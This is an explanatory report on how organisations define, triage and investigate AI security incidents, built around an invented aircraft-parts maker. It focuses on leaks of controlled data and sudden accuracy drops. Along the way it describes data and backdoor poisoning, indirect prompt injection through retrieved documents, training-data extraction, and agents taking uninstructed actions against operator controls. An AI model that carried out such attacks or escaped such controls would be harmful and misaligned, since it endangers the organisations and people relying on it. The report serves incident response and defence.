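# Defining AI Security Incidents: Leaks of Controlled Data and Sudden Performance Drops as Signs of Data Poisoning

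## The parts of an AI system and the two warning signs

An AI security incident is an event that harms, or imminently threatens, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its data. An "event" here is any departure from expected behaviour, before anyone has judged whether it is an incident. Definitions differ, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate categories for attacks on AI and for harm from its misuse or malfunction.

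Output leaks and sudden performance drops are hard to classify under any definition of an AI security incident. In an output leak, a model shows controlled data (information that law, contract or policy allows only certain people to see) to someone outside that group. In a sudden performance drop, a model that worked well last week makes far more mistakes this week. An attacker who tampered with the system's data could cause either, but a wrong folder permission can also cause a leak, and a new camera can cause a drop.

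The examples come from Halvern Aero, an invented company that makes aircraft parts, some of them under US government contracts. Halvern runs two AI systems. The first is a document assistant that answers engineers' questions about materials, tolerances and test procedures. Halvern fine-tuned it on controlled specifications, which it also looks up when answering questions. The second is a defect classifier that uses photographs of finished parts to classify them as sound or defective. Halvern retrains it every week on new photographs that inspectors have labelled.

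### How a model is built and put to work

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates quantities, from generative AI, which produces new text or images. Halvern has one system of each kind.

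The classifier is the simpler case. Its developers collect photographs, each labeled with the right answer. A training program runs the photographs through the model, computes a number (the loss) that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this process many times. The developers then test the model and deploy it, which means using it on new, unlabeled photographs. Because these photographs have no labels, nobody knows the deployed classifier's error rate until a person checks some of the parts.

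Training a language model usually involves more organisations. A large developer first pre-trains a foundation model on text gathered mostly from the internet, by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A customer such as Halvern can fine-tune the result again on its own documents. Because several organisations may have contributed data by then, an investigator at Halvern can inspect the company's own fine-tuning set but probably not the foundation model's pre-training text.

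A deployed model runs inside other software. The application's developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. In retrieval-augmented generation, when an engineer asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The software may also let the model call tools, such as a database or a mail program, and add the results to its input. Instructions and data therefore reach the model through the same channel, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the source of many security weaknesses in language-model applications. A sentence in a retrieved document can act as a command, and an attack that plants such a sentence is called an indirect prompt injection.

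*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) depicts an AI system as two environments, one for training and one for operation, and assumes that data from operation flows back into training. Halvern's classifier works this way. A photograph that arrives as an input on Monday can be a training example by the weekend, so anyone who can influence the inputs or the inspectors' labels has some influence over next week's model.

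### Where the data sits

If a fragment of a specification appears in a model's output, either the model made it up or it came from one of a few possible sources.

| Place | What it holds | Example at Halvern |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Examples used in training and fine-tuning | Controlled specifications; labelled photographs |
| Weights | What training left behind, sometimes including passages of the original text | A table of tolerances that the assistant can reproduce without looking it up |
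| Retrieval store | Documents that the software searches for each question | The current specifications |
| Conversation context | The system prompt, the question, retrieved passages and earlier messages | A drawing note that an engineer pasted in |
| Memory | Notes kept from one conversation for use in later ones | An engineer's project and part numbers |
| Tools | Outside systems that the model can query or operate | The parts inventory |
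| Logs | Records of inputs and outputs, at the company and at its suppliers | Complete questions and answers |

Halvern's staff can search the other places for a sentence and delete it, but they can't do this with the weights, which are only numbers. Text stored in the weights appears only when some input makes the model produce it. This storage is called memorisation. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe one way to exploit it. The attacker gives the model an opening that could plausibly come before private text, generates many continuations, and uses statistical tests to pick out those that were in the training data.

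Context and logs are easier to overlook because people add data to them during ordinary work. The interim head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. No attacker was involved. An internal review found no classified files, and CISA said the official had permission to use the tool.

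What happens to such text afterwards depends on companies the user may never have heard of. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys over five months. Each fake was a canary, a unique string whose later appearance or use reveals where the text has been. The researchers found evidence that data had escaped from at least three providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake cloud-service keys and tried some of them within hours. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts through standard logging, without any break-in. If a Halvern specification turned up on the internet, it could therefore have come from a supplier's log just as plausibly as from the assistant.

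### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties fails: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. It fails if Halvern's assistant answers a visiting supplier with a paragraph from a controlled specification. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised change. It fails if someone relabels photographs of cracked brackets as sound and the classifier learns to pass cracked brackets. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), describes "sponge examples", which are inputs crafted to consume as much computing power as possible. These could make availability fail by slowing the assistant until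 engineers gave up on it.

Sources use these three terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues mostly write "privacy" where traditional security writing has "confidentiality". They also count poisoning that makes a model worse in general as an attack on availability, since users no longer get reliable service, while AISI Japan puts model malfunction under integrity. Two competent analysts could therefore agree on all the facts of the bad week at Halvern's inspection line and still classify it differently.

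### Controlled data and CUI

The main type of controlled data here is controlled unclassified information (CUI), the US government's category for information that is not classified but still needs protection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) governs this category. It covers information that the government, or another body acting for it, creates or possesses, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling. The rule binds federal agencies directly and companies through their contracts and other agreements.

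A specification that Halvern received under a defence contract may well be CUI. Its drawing of a bracket it designed for a commercial customer, with no government involvement, is not CUI, but a contract may still make the drawing controlled data, and export law may restrict it too.

Two definitions in the rule bear directly on AI outputs. Unauthorised disclosure includes unintentional disclosure, so a leak counts even if nobody attacked the system or was careless. The rule also treats "re-use" as a form of handling, and this covers restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document as well as copying it. An assistant that rewrites a controlled test procedure in friendly prose has therefore probably produced more controlled material, which a filter that checks only for exact copies would miss. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), written jointly with US, New Zealand and UK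 agencies, recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as the data that went in, which avoids arguments over each paraphrase.

### Drift and data poisoning

Models become less accurate without anyone attacking them when their inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, change over time. This change is called drift. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the resulting decline natural and expected, and gives some examples. A data feed switches from miles to kilometres. A new type of malware appears that was not in an antivirus model's training data. Two companies merge, staff begin opening each other's files, and a security model wrongly flags the new pattern as an intrusion. At Halvern, a new coating that makes sound parts look darker would cause drift.

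Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behaviour. Some poisoning degrades a model across the board, while other kinds affect only inputs that the attacker has chosen. What separates poisoning from ordinary bad data is intent: a tired inspector who mislabels two hundred photographs may do the same damage as a saboteur. (AISI Japan reserves the term for training data and calls tampering with retrieved documents "knowledge poisoning". The wider sense suits Halvern better, because the same specifications feed both the fine-tuning set and the retrieval store.)

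The joint guidance gives a rule of thumb that gradual decline is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be a poisoning attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but the guidance's own example of the miles and kilometres shows how it can fail. A change of units takes effect all at once, so accuracy may drop abruptly without an attack.

### Why the sign does not settle the cause

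Suppose Halvern's assistant shows a contractor what looks like a paragraph from a specification that the contractor has no right to read. Someone may have saved the file in a folder open to everyone, where the software found it. The model may have memorised the paragraph during fine-tuning. A colleague may have pasted it into the same conversation earlier, or the assistant's memory may have carried it over from another project. It may also have been an attack, in which the contractor extracted the paragraph with repeated prompts or somebody planted a document containing hidden instructions. Or the model may have invented the paragraph.

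These problems need different repairs. Correcting the folder's permissions fixes the misplaced file, perhaps within the hour, but it doesn't remove memorised text, because permissions control access to documents and the text is in the model's weights. If somebody planted a document, Halvern needs to delete it and also find out who put it there and what else that person touched.

If Halvern misjudges why its classifier is suddenly missing more defects, its response can make the problem worse. The cause might be a new camera, a software update that resizes the images, a training run that stopped halfway, a new alloy or a batch of careless labels. Poisoned photographs would look much the same on the accuracy chart. The standard treatment for drift is to retrain on the latest data, which Halvern already does every week, but if somebody has poisoned that data, retraining gives the model more of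 it. Returning to an older version would then be safer, but it would be a poor choice if the cause was a new alloy that the older version had never seen. Whether Halvern has to notify a customer or an authority, and how soon, may also depend on the cause.

Tampered data can cause both leaks and performance drops. AISI Japan lists training-data leakage and model malfunction among the effects of data poisoning. However, organisations tend to treat a leak as a confidentiality failure for security or privacy staff, and a performance drop as a quality problem for the engineers who maintain the model.

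The evidence for malfunction is broader than the evidence for leakage. For malfunction, AISI Japan cites demonstrations on image classifiers, language models, image generators and models of tabular data. For leakage, it cites a single study, which attacked logistic regression models and neural networks but no large language models. The attacker in that study had to insert training data and also send the model a very large number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues, however, list backdoor poisoning, which plants a behaviour triggered by a particular signal, among the privacy threats to generative AI. An attacker can also tamper with the training program instead of the data, so that the model memorises far more than it should. A leak at Halvern is therefore a reason to check the data's history, but on its own it is weak evidence that anyone poisoned the data.

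Even a specialist's checklist can omit data poisoning as a possible cause of a leak. Kiribuchi and colleagues include a table for working backwards from an observed impact to the attacks that might explain it. Under training-data leakage, the table lists only attacks that gather information from a finished model, although their detailed literature survey, one page later, includes data poisoning as another route. An analyst who started from the leak and used only the table would never look at the training set.

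## How to define and classify an AI security incident

No definition of an AI incident is widely accepted, according to the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), which the software-security organisation OWASP commissioned from a panel of practitioners. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll of the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes that remark and explains that the label still affects which staff respond, which procedure they follow, and whether regulatory or contractual duties apply. If Halvern treats its classifier's bad week as a quality problem, the engineers will probably retrain the model, whereas treating it as a possible security incident means somebody will copy the training data first.

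The competing definitions disagree mostly about whether an incident needs an attacker and whether it needs actual harm.

### Definitions built around an attack

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon described their two categories as AI "under attack" and AI "misuse or malfunction". Their definition of an attack takes its wording from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between US agencies and companies. The definition covers any event that, "without lawful authority", harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. Their examples include data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. The second category covers incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, such as hallucinations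 and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

The phrase "without lawful authority" could mean "without permission" or "by an attacker". Suppose that a colleague saves a controlled specification in an open folder, and Halvern's assistant shows it to someone in the sales department. The leak is an incident under the first meaning, because nobody had the authority to show the file to sales, but not under the second, because there was no attack.

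Raunak and Cihon's one-line summaries of their two categories make the problem worse, because both exclude the accidental leak. The first describes attacks as "adversarial compromise", and an accident is not adversarial. The second covers harm "aside from compromise of security properties", and confidentiality is a security property. Only their fuller definition of misuse or malfunction can include the leak, and only if the leak caused harm.

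An older US statute has a definition of a cybersecurity incident that works better here. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, quotes it. The definition resembles the JCDC wording but also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies. Showing CUI to an employee who has no right to it breaks a policy whether or not an attacker is involved, so a company that copies the JCDC wording should add this clause.

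Insiders are another hard case for "lawful authority". A Halvern inspector with permission to label photographs could deliberately label cracked brackets as sound. A good definition explicitly includes the misuse of permitted access, so that nobody has to argue during an investigation about whether it counts.

SecurityWeek reported that CISA used a variant of this definition in an exercise with more than 50 AI experts. The variant counted an event as an incident only if it disrupted the system's behaviour and required intervention. That threshold works for a performance drop but poorly for a leak, because an assistant that quotes a file from an open folder is working as its developers built it.

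*When the Playbook Breaks*, a Cloud Security Alliance article by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), gives the narrowest definition. It counts only compromises through AI-specific attack methods that traditional security systems cannot identify. The reason given is that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records an ordinary successful request. This is a good reason to monitor prompts and outputs, but a poor way to decide what counts as an AI security incident. If a thief logged in with a stolen password and relabelled Halvern's photographs, a conventional tool might well notice the login, and the poisoned classifier would then fall outside the definition. This is presumably unintended, because the article lists data poisoning as an example.

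Attackers can also use AI as a tool. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes AI as a victim from AI as a deceiver, such as when it writes convincing phishing emails, and says the JCDC wording does not cover AI as a deceiver. If an AI-written email fools a Halvern clerk, Halvern should therefore classify it as an ordinary security incident rather than an AI security incident.

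### Definitions built around harm

In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system behaves in an unwanted or unexpected way and directly or indirectly harms, or could harm, people or property (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The harm may be intentional or not, so the definition doesn't require an attacker. A classifier that passes cracked aircraft brackets clearly qualifies, whatever the cause. A leak is less certain, because Halvern would have to argue that a controlled specification is property.

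The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also bases its definition on harm, including violations of intellectual-property rights. OWASP calls the OECD definition the most useful one available, but its own guide uses a much wider one that covers any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". Both warning signs easily meet OWASP's definition, as does every wrong answer that Halvern's assistant gives about a bolt.

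The AI Safety Institute instead defines an AI incident as an event in which a system departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation is prepared to accept. Halvern can use this definition to ignore trivial errors, provided that it decides in advance how many missed defects it will accept. The institute also observes that staff often can't recognise an AI incident at the time, because it looks like an ordinary cybersecurity incident until they trace its cause to the AI system.

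### Newer government texts

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA defined another kind of incident, the "SI control incident", for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so behaviour produced by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor doesn't count.

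An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The executive describes the definition accurately, but the agencies present the new definition alongside the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which still applies when an attacker hijacks a system. The new term has little use for Halvern because its classifier takes no actions of its own and its assistant mostly answers questions.

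General guidance will take longer. NIST said in a November 2026 workshop report that it plans to update SP 800-61, its main incident response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants also asked for consistent classification terms and common report formats. For now, Halvern has to write its own definition.

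### Three hard cases

The table applies the main definitions to an accidental leak to an employee, a performance drop that nobody can yet explain, and a leak that an output filter blocked. Several entries depend on interpretation.

| Definition | Leak to an employee, no attacker | Unexplained drop | Leak stopped by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC wording, used by Raunak and Cihon | Depends on "without lawful authority" | Only if someone tampered | Yes, if the threat was imminent |
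| Misuse or malfunction, from Raunak and Cihon | Only if it caused harm | Only if it caused harm | No |
| CISA's exercise, from SecurityWeek | No, unless behaviour was disrupted | Yes, if large enough to need intervention | No |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | No | Only if an AI-specific attack caused it | No |
| Brennen | Yes, if it could harm people or property | Yes, if it could harm people or property | Probably, as potential harm |
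| OWASP | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it raised the risk |
| AI Safety Institute | If beyond the organisation's tolerance | If beyond the organisation's tolerance | Probably not |

Halvern should count the leak to an employee as an incident, since the CUI rule covers unintentional disclosure too. The colleague in sales may also forward the paragraph to a customer.

The unexplained drop is harder to classify, because the attack-based definitions depend on whether an attack caused it, and nobody knows that yet. Halvern has to decide whether to investigate before it finds out. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that no system go into use without a short-term containment plan to cover that period.

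The October guidance is about agents, but its concept of a "near-miss" is also helpful for the filtered leak. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Halvern should record and investigate near-misses, because a filter that caught one exact sentence may miss a paraphrase of it.

### Why sorting by cause fails at the first alert

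An organisation also needs categories for the cases it opens. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), illustrates the difficulty of classifying them. Its summary sorts incidents into performance and robustness failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse. It classes model drift as a performance failure and data poisoning as a security vulnerability. Brennen also separates the two, listing drift under unintentional failures and poisoning under intentional ones.

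This is sensible as a list of causes. But according to CoSAI's table of monitoring signals, the same monitor, "model drift detection", can detect data poisoning, drift and gradual degradation. When that alarm sounds at Halvern, the analyst can't choose between the two categories without knowing the cause.

CoSAI's triage procedure has responders confirm that the event is a security incident and then classify it under a different taxonomy, with five domains: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Poisoning and data leakage are both in the data domain, but drift isn't in any of the five. CoSAI describes data leakage as "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of sensitive data", with hackers as the example, so the description only loosely fits an assistant that volunteers a specification to the wrong employee.

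OWASP sorts its "indicators of AI compromise" by the layer of the system in which they appear. Indicators at the model layer include sudden drops in accuracy, especially for particular classes, and changed behaviour after retraining. Those at the runtime layer include unexpected confidential data in outputs. The guide therefore lists both of Halvern's warning signs. The word "compromise" is too strong, though, because these signs justify opening a case but don't establish an attack. OWASP says elsewhere in the guide that unexplained degradation can come from corrupted weights, poisoning or a silent infrastructure fault.

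### Four separate fields

A practical way to classify an incident is to record the symptom, the cause, the confidence in that cause, and the impact separately. The symptom is what someone observed, such as "the assistant showed a contractor two sentences resembling a controlled test procedure". Staff can record it within minutes. The cause field can list several possible causes, each with its own confidence rating. Impact is the damage so far and the damage that could plausibly follow.

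Common forms don't do this. OWASP's reporting template has a single entry for "Incident Type/Cause", which encourages the person on duty to guess. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) requires an incident register to include the dates of occurrence and discovery, a description, the actions taken and who received any report. Halvern would need all of these fields too, but none is dedicated to the cause or to doubt about it.

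Here is how one case at the classifier might develop.

| Day | Symptom | Leading cause | Confidence | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Missed bracket defects rose from 1% to 6% | New camera, or tampering with labels | Suspected for both | High: bad brackets are in the warehouse |
| Thursday | The same | Wrong labels on 200 photographs | Probable | Critical: one shipment has left |
| Following Tuesday | The same | Wrong labels confirmed; deliberate poisoning not yet | Confirmed for the labels, probable for poisoning | Critical |

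Nobody had to close a "quality" case and open a "security" one, and the evidence collected on Monday stayed in the same file. Impact rose on Thursday because of a shipment, not because of the investigators' opinion about the cause.

### Model wording and triggers

Halvern's definition of an output leak could read:

An output leak occurs when a model's output reveals controlled data to someone not entitled to see it, whether the output copies, paraphrases or summarises the data. Every output leak is an AI security incident, even if no attacker is involved or the recipient is an employee. If a control stops the output before an unauthorised person sees it, staff record a near miss and investigate its source as they would for a leak.

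For performance, the company needs a number and a period. It could write:

A sudden performance drop occurs when a deployed model's results on a named measure fall below the system's baseline by more than its written limit within its written period. Staff open a case at once and treat tampering as a suspected cause until evidence rules it out. The drop is an AI security incident if the probable or confirmed cause is tampering, misuse of permitted access, or an unapproved change to the data, model or software.

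The two definitions deliberately differ because a leak breaches confidentiality whatever its cause, while a loss of accuracy may be ordinary drift. Engineers can handle the loss as a malfunction once they have shown that drift caused it. If the investigation finds no probable cause, investigators should record the loss as "unexplained" rather than "drift", because drift is a finding that needs evidence.

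Written triggers tell staff when to open a case without first debating what happened. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to document in advance how each system degrades, what drift looks like in it, and where a compromise could hide behind normal behaviour. For Halvern that might produce these triggers:

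- A person or filter finds a controlled-data marking, a canary, or a passage resembling a controlled document in an output meant for someone without access.
- Text from a controlled document turns up outside the company, and the assistant could have been the source.
- The classifier falls past its limit on a fixed test set or on parts that inspectors have rechecked.
- Results for one type of part or defect collapse, even if the overall average looks fine.
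- Behaviour changes sharply just after retraining, a software update or a change of supplier.
- The hash of the model file differs from the approved one.

Some signals are more informative in combination. OWASP gives the example of an alert that triggers only when the model's confidence drops by 20% while unusual inputs triple. Such a rule produces fewer false alarms than either condition alone, but it would miss poisoned training labels that left the inputs looking normal. Halvern could use combined rules to decide which cases to examine first, and still open a case on a clear fall in accuracy alone.

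Someone must have the authority to declare an incident. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and for taking a model offline, while the AI engineer does the work. An engineer who sees a suspicious output after hours should be able to open a case without finding the commander first.

### From suspected to confirmed

The following grades describe confidence in the cause of an incident, which may be only suspected even when the symptom is certain. Confidence should rise only when the evidence for that cause gets stronger.

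| Grade | Evidence required | Example: output leak | Example: performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The cause could produce the symptom, and nothing has excluded it | The output resembles a specification in the retrieval store | Missed defects rose after the weekly retraining |
| Probable | Evidence specific to this cause, and checks that weaken the main alternatives | A log shows that the software retrieved the specification from an open folder | Bracket labels changed before the retraining, while the camera and software stayed the same |
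| Confirmed | A record directly linking cause to symptom, or a controlled test that removes the cause and the symptom together | The logged input contains the passage, and the output repeats it | Retraining with corrected labels, and no other change, restores accuracy |

The retraining test in the last row confirms that wrong labels caused the drop, but not that anyone meant to cause it. To confirm poisoning, Halvern would also need evidence of deliberate alteration, such as a session in which an intruder changed only the labels of cracked brackets. Similarly, an open folder may explain how the leaked text reached the output, but not who opened the folder or why.

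Reproducing the symptom is useful but shouldn't be required. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators must rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. If Halvern repeats the contractor's question and gets a harmless answer, it has learned little about what happened the first time.

Investigators should also be able to lower the grade. If Thursday's investigators find that the label changes came from an approved correction, they should return tampering to "suspected" or remove it from the classification, and record the reason.

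### Severity

OWASP scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on five dimensions, which Meghnagi and colleagues list as AI functionality and performance, data and intellectual property, operational availability, reputation and finance, and remediation effort. The highest score becomes the overall severity:

severity = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅)

Suppose a leak scores 2 for functionality, 4 for data, 2 for availability, and 1 for each of the others. Its severity is 4, the highest of these scores. If the company used the average instead, the severity would be 2, and a serious disclosure would rank as a medium problem because the assistant was otherwise running well.

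The rule's weakness is that any one dimension can give a case the highest rating. A harmless fault could be rated "critical" only because fixing it requires expensive retraining. Halvern would do better to use remediation effort for planning and leave it out of the score used to set response times. Its table might look like this:

| Level | Output leak | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | A filter stopped the output, and nobody unauthorised saw it | The drop appeared in testing, before the model went into use |
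| 2, medium | An employee saw a fragment, and logs show that it went no further | The classifier rejects too many sound parts, so inspectors must recheck them |
| 3, high | An outsider saw controlled data, or Halvern cannot tell who did | The classifier passed defective parts, but they are still in the factory |
| 4, critical | Controlled data reached the public, a hostile party or someone whom export law bars | Defective parts may have left the factory |

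The severity level depends on impact, so uncertainty about the cause shouldn't lower it. Halvern must stop a shipment of cracked brackets whether the classifier failed because of sabotage or a dirty lens. When facts are missing, staff should score the worst plausible impact and revise it later. Meghnagi and colleagues similarly recommend that severity account for what a model could have reached as well as what it did. If the leaking assistant had access to 4,000 specifications, the one paragraph seen in its output may be a small part of the loss.

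An incident's severity determines the scale of the response. For critical and high incidents, OWASP recommends immediately assembling a team of security staff, AI engineers, lawyers and communications staff, while a smaller team may handle a low one. An incident with a low internal score may still have to be reported by law, because legal reporting duties use their own definitions.

### How wide the definition should be

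One reasonable objection to a broad definition is that it overwhelms responders. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents involved no attacker, so a security team that owned every AI failure would spend most of its time on problems that engineers understand better. People who investigate false alarms every day also stop investigating them carefully.

But Halvern can't use the 95% figure to judge how likely a particular drop is to have an innocent cause. The incidents took place between 1988 and 2021 and were collected from public media reports. A successful poisoning attack that nobody recognised would either be missing from such a collection or appear in it as an ordinary failure.

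A worse problem with a narrow definition is that it's circular. Staff need evidence of an attack to open a case, but they need an open case to preserve and examine the evidence. The delay matters particularly at Halvern because the classifier retrains every week. Three weeks of discussion about whether the drop is a security issue would mean three more rounds of training on the suspect photographs.

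People who run industrial control systems have argued about this for years. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* argues that a cyber incident need not be malicious, that unintentional incidents can have the same effects as malicious ones, and that a malicious incident can look unintentional. It also quotes a complaint that organisational separation keeps the people best placed to detect a problem from naming it. At Halvern, those people are the inspectors and model engineers, who would see a performance drop long before the security office did.

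Cases should be easy to open and harder to escalate. An ordinary wrong answer doesn't meet any trigger, so it doesn't open a case. For a low-severity case with only suspected causes, one engineer and one security analyst might need an hour to save the evidence, check the obvious explanations and decide whether to continue. More people join only if the severity is higher or the evidence is stronger. If most performance cases turn out to have harmless causes, Halvern can widen the limit that triggers them. It shouldn't relax the trigger for controlled data in the same way, since a single real leak can be serious.

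Even a broad set of triggers will miss some attacks. An attacker who corrupts a few labels each week may keep every weekly change within the limit, and one who targets a single rare defect may barely change the average. Halvern therefore needs a second limit, on the total decline from a fixed older baseline, and separate checks on the defects that matter most.

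## What to record beforehand and preserve in the first hours

Halvern's investigators need evidence such as a log of retrieved documents or a history of label changes to raise a cause from "suspected" to "probable", and they can't create these records after the event. Saul finds that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) often have no record of prompts and answers, model versions or access to training data.

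### Which record answers which question

The table lists what Halvern should record. Many of the fields come from lists by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | Time, user, session number, full prompt, raw output | Who saw what, and what had they asked? |
| Retrieval log | Passages, document versions, whether the software allowed or refused access | Did the text come from the retrieval store, and could this user open the document? |
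| Tool log | Tool name, parameters, result, amount of data returned | Did another system supply the text, or send it elsewhere? |
| Version log | Model, system prompt, filters, software, settings such as temperature | What changed shortly before the behaviour did? |
| Provenance record | Source, editor, date and hash of each item of data | Who added or altered the data? |
| Model snapshots | Saved weights, with the list of data that trained them | Did last month's model make the same mistake? |
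| Fixed test set | Checked examples and each version's scores on them | Did the model get worse, or did the work get harder? |

Suppose a contractor reports a suspicious paragraph. An investigator can use the session number to find the question, the retrieved passages and the output. If the paragraph is among the passages, it came from the retrieval store. If it is nowhere in the model's input, it becomes more likely that the model memorised or invented it. The investigator can't tell these cases apart without the retrieval log.

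The log needs the passage itself, or at least the document's version, because the document's name is of little use if someone has since edited the document. Halvern should also save the output both before and after filtering, because a log of only what the user saw omits anything that a filter removed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches records to the kinds of cause that investigators can test for with them. System prompts and change logs help test for faults in the system's design or training. User prompts and retrieved material help test for causes in a particular conversation, such as a planted instruction. A company that keeps only conversations can therefore investigate a prompt injection fairly well, but not a bad update.

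Default settings may not collect any of this. According to AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*, published in 2024, the company's Bedrock service records that someone called a model, but it logs prompts and responses only if the customer turns that feature on. An intruder with enough access can turn it off. Halvern should set an alert for any change to its logging settings and keep copies of the logs where the assistant's administrators can't edit them.

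Saul also recommends a reference card that links each investigation question to a log and a ready-made query, and a drill in which analysts have to find the evidence. During a drill, analysts might discover that the retrieval log and the interaction log use different session numbers.

### Provenance records, snapshots and baselines

For the classifier, a provenance record covers each photograph's camera and date, the inspector who labelled it, and every later change of label. It also includes a hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so a mismatch shows that the file was altered. People who can edit the photographs should not be able to replace the stored hashes.

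A matching hash doesn't mean the data was right in the first place. If an inspector deliberately labels a cracked bracket as sound before the system computes the hash, the hash will still match in later checks. The inspector's name and the time are more useful in that case, because investigators can use them to find everything else the same person labelled.

OWASP advises responders to secure a snapshot of any model that learns continuously. Halvern's classifier changes weekly, so the company should save each version with its training code, settings and a list of the exact photographs and labels. It could keep every weekly version for six months and one version a month after that. If it keeps only recent versions and somebody has been corrupting a few labels a week for months, every surviving version may have been trained on corrupted labels.

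CoSAI adds that developers should track which user inputs end up in training data. At Halvern, this would let an investigator trace a suspicious photograph to every model version trained on it.

The fixed test set might contain 2,000 photographs that two inspectors have checked independently. Halvern must never train on them, and only a few people should be able to change them. Engineers run every new version on the set and record its scores by part and by defect as part of the baseline. If 40 of the photographs show cracked brackets and a new version misses 20 of those it used to catch, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although the classifier now misses half the cracks.

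A fixed set also goes out of date. It contains no examples of a coating that Halvern introduced last month, so engineers need a second set of recent, rechecked parts. The statistical comparison of the two sets with the baseline comes later in the investigation. For the assistant, engineers need a list of questions with checked answers, including questions to ask from test accounts without access to controlled specifications. Halvern can also plant canaries in those specifications.

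### Why replaying a prompt may not reproduce the output

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that even at this setting, a prompt can produce one output when the computer processes it alone and another when it processes it in a batch with other prompts.

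This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. If a machine kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it there. If it added the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but sometimes the two highest scores are almost equal and a tiny difference changes the chosen token. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too.

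*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes research by Thinking Machines Lab on what changes the order of additions. Hosting services often process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change how the software groups its additions. Halvern can't recreate the original batch because it doesn't know who else was using the service at the time.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order fixed and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with eight billion parameters, but throughput fell by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Another project, LLM-42, enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how many of them there are.

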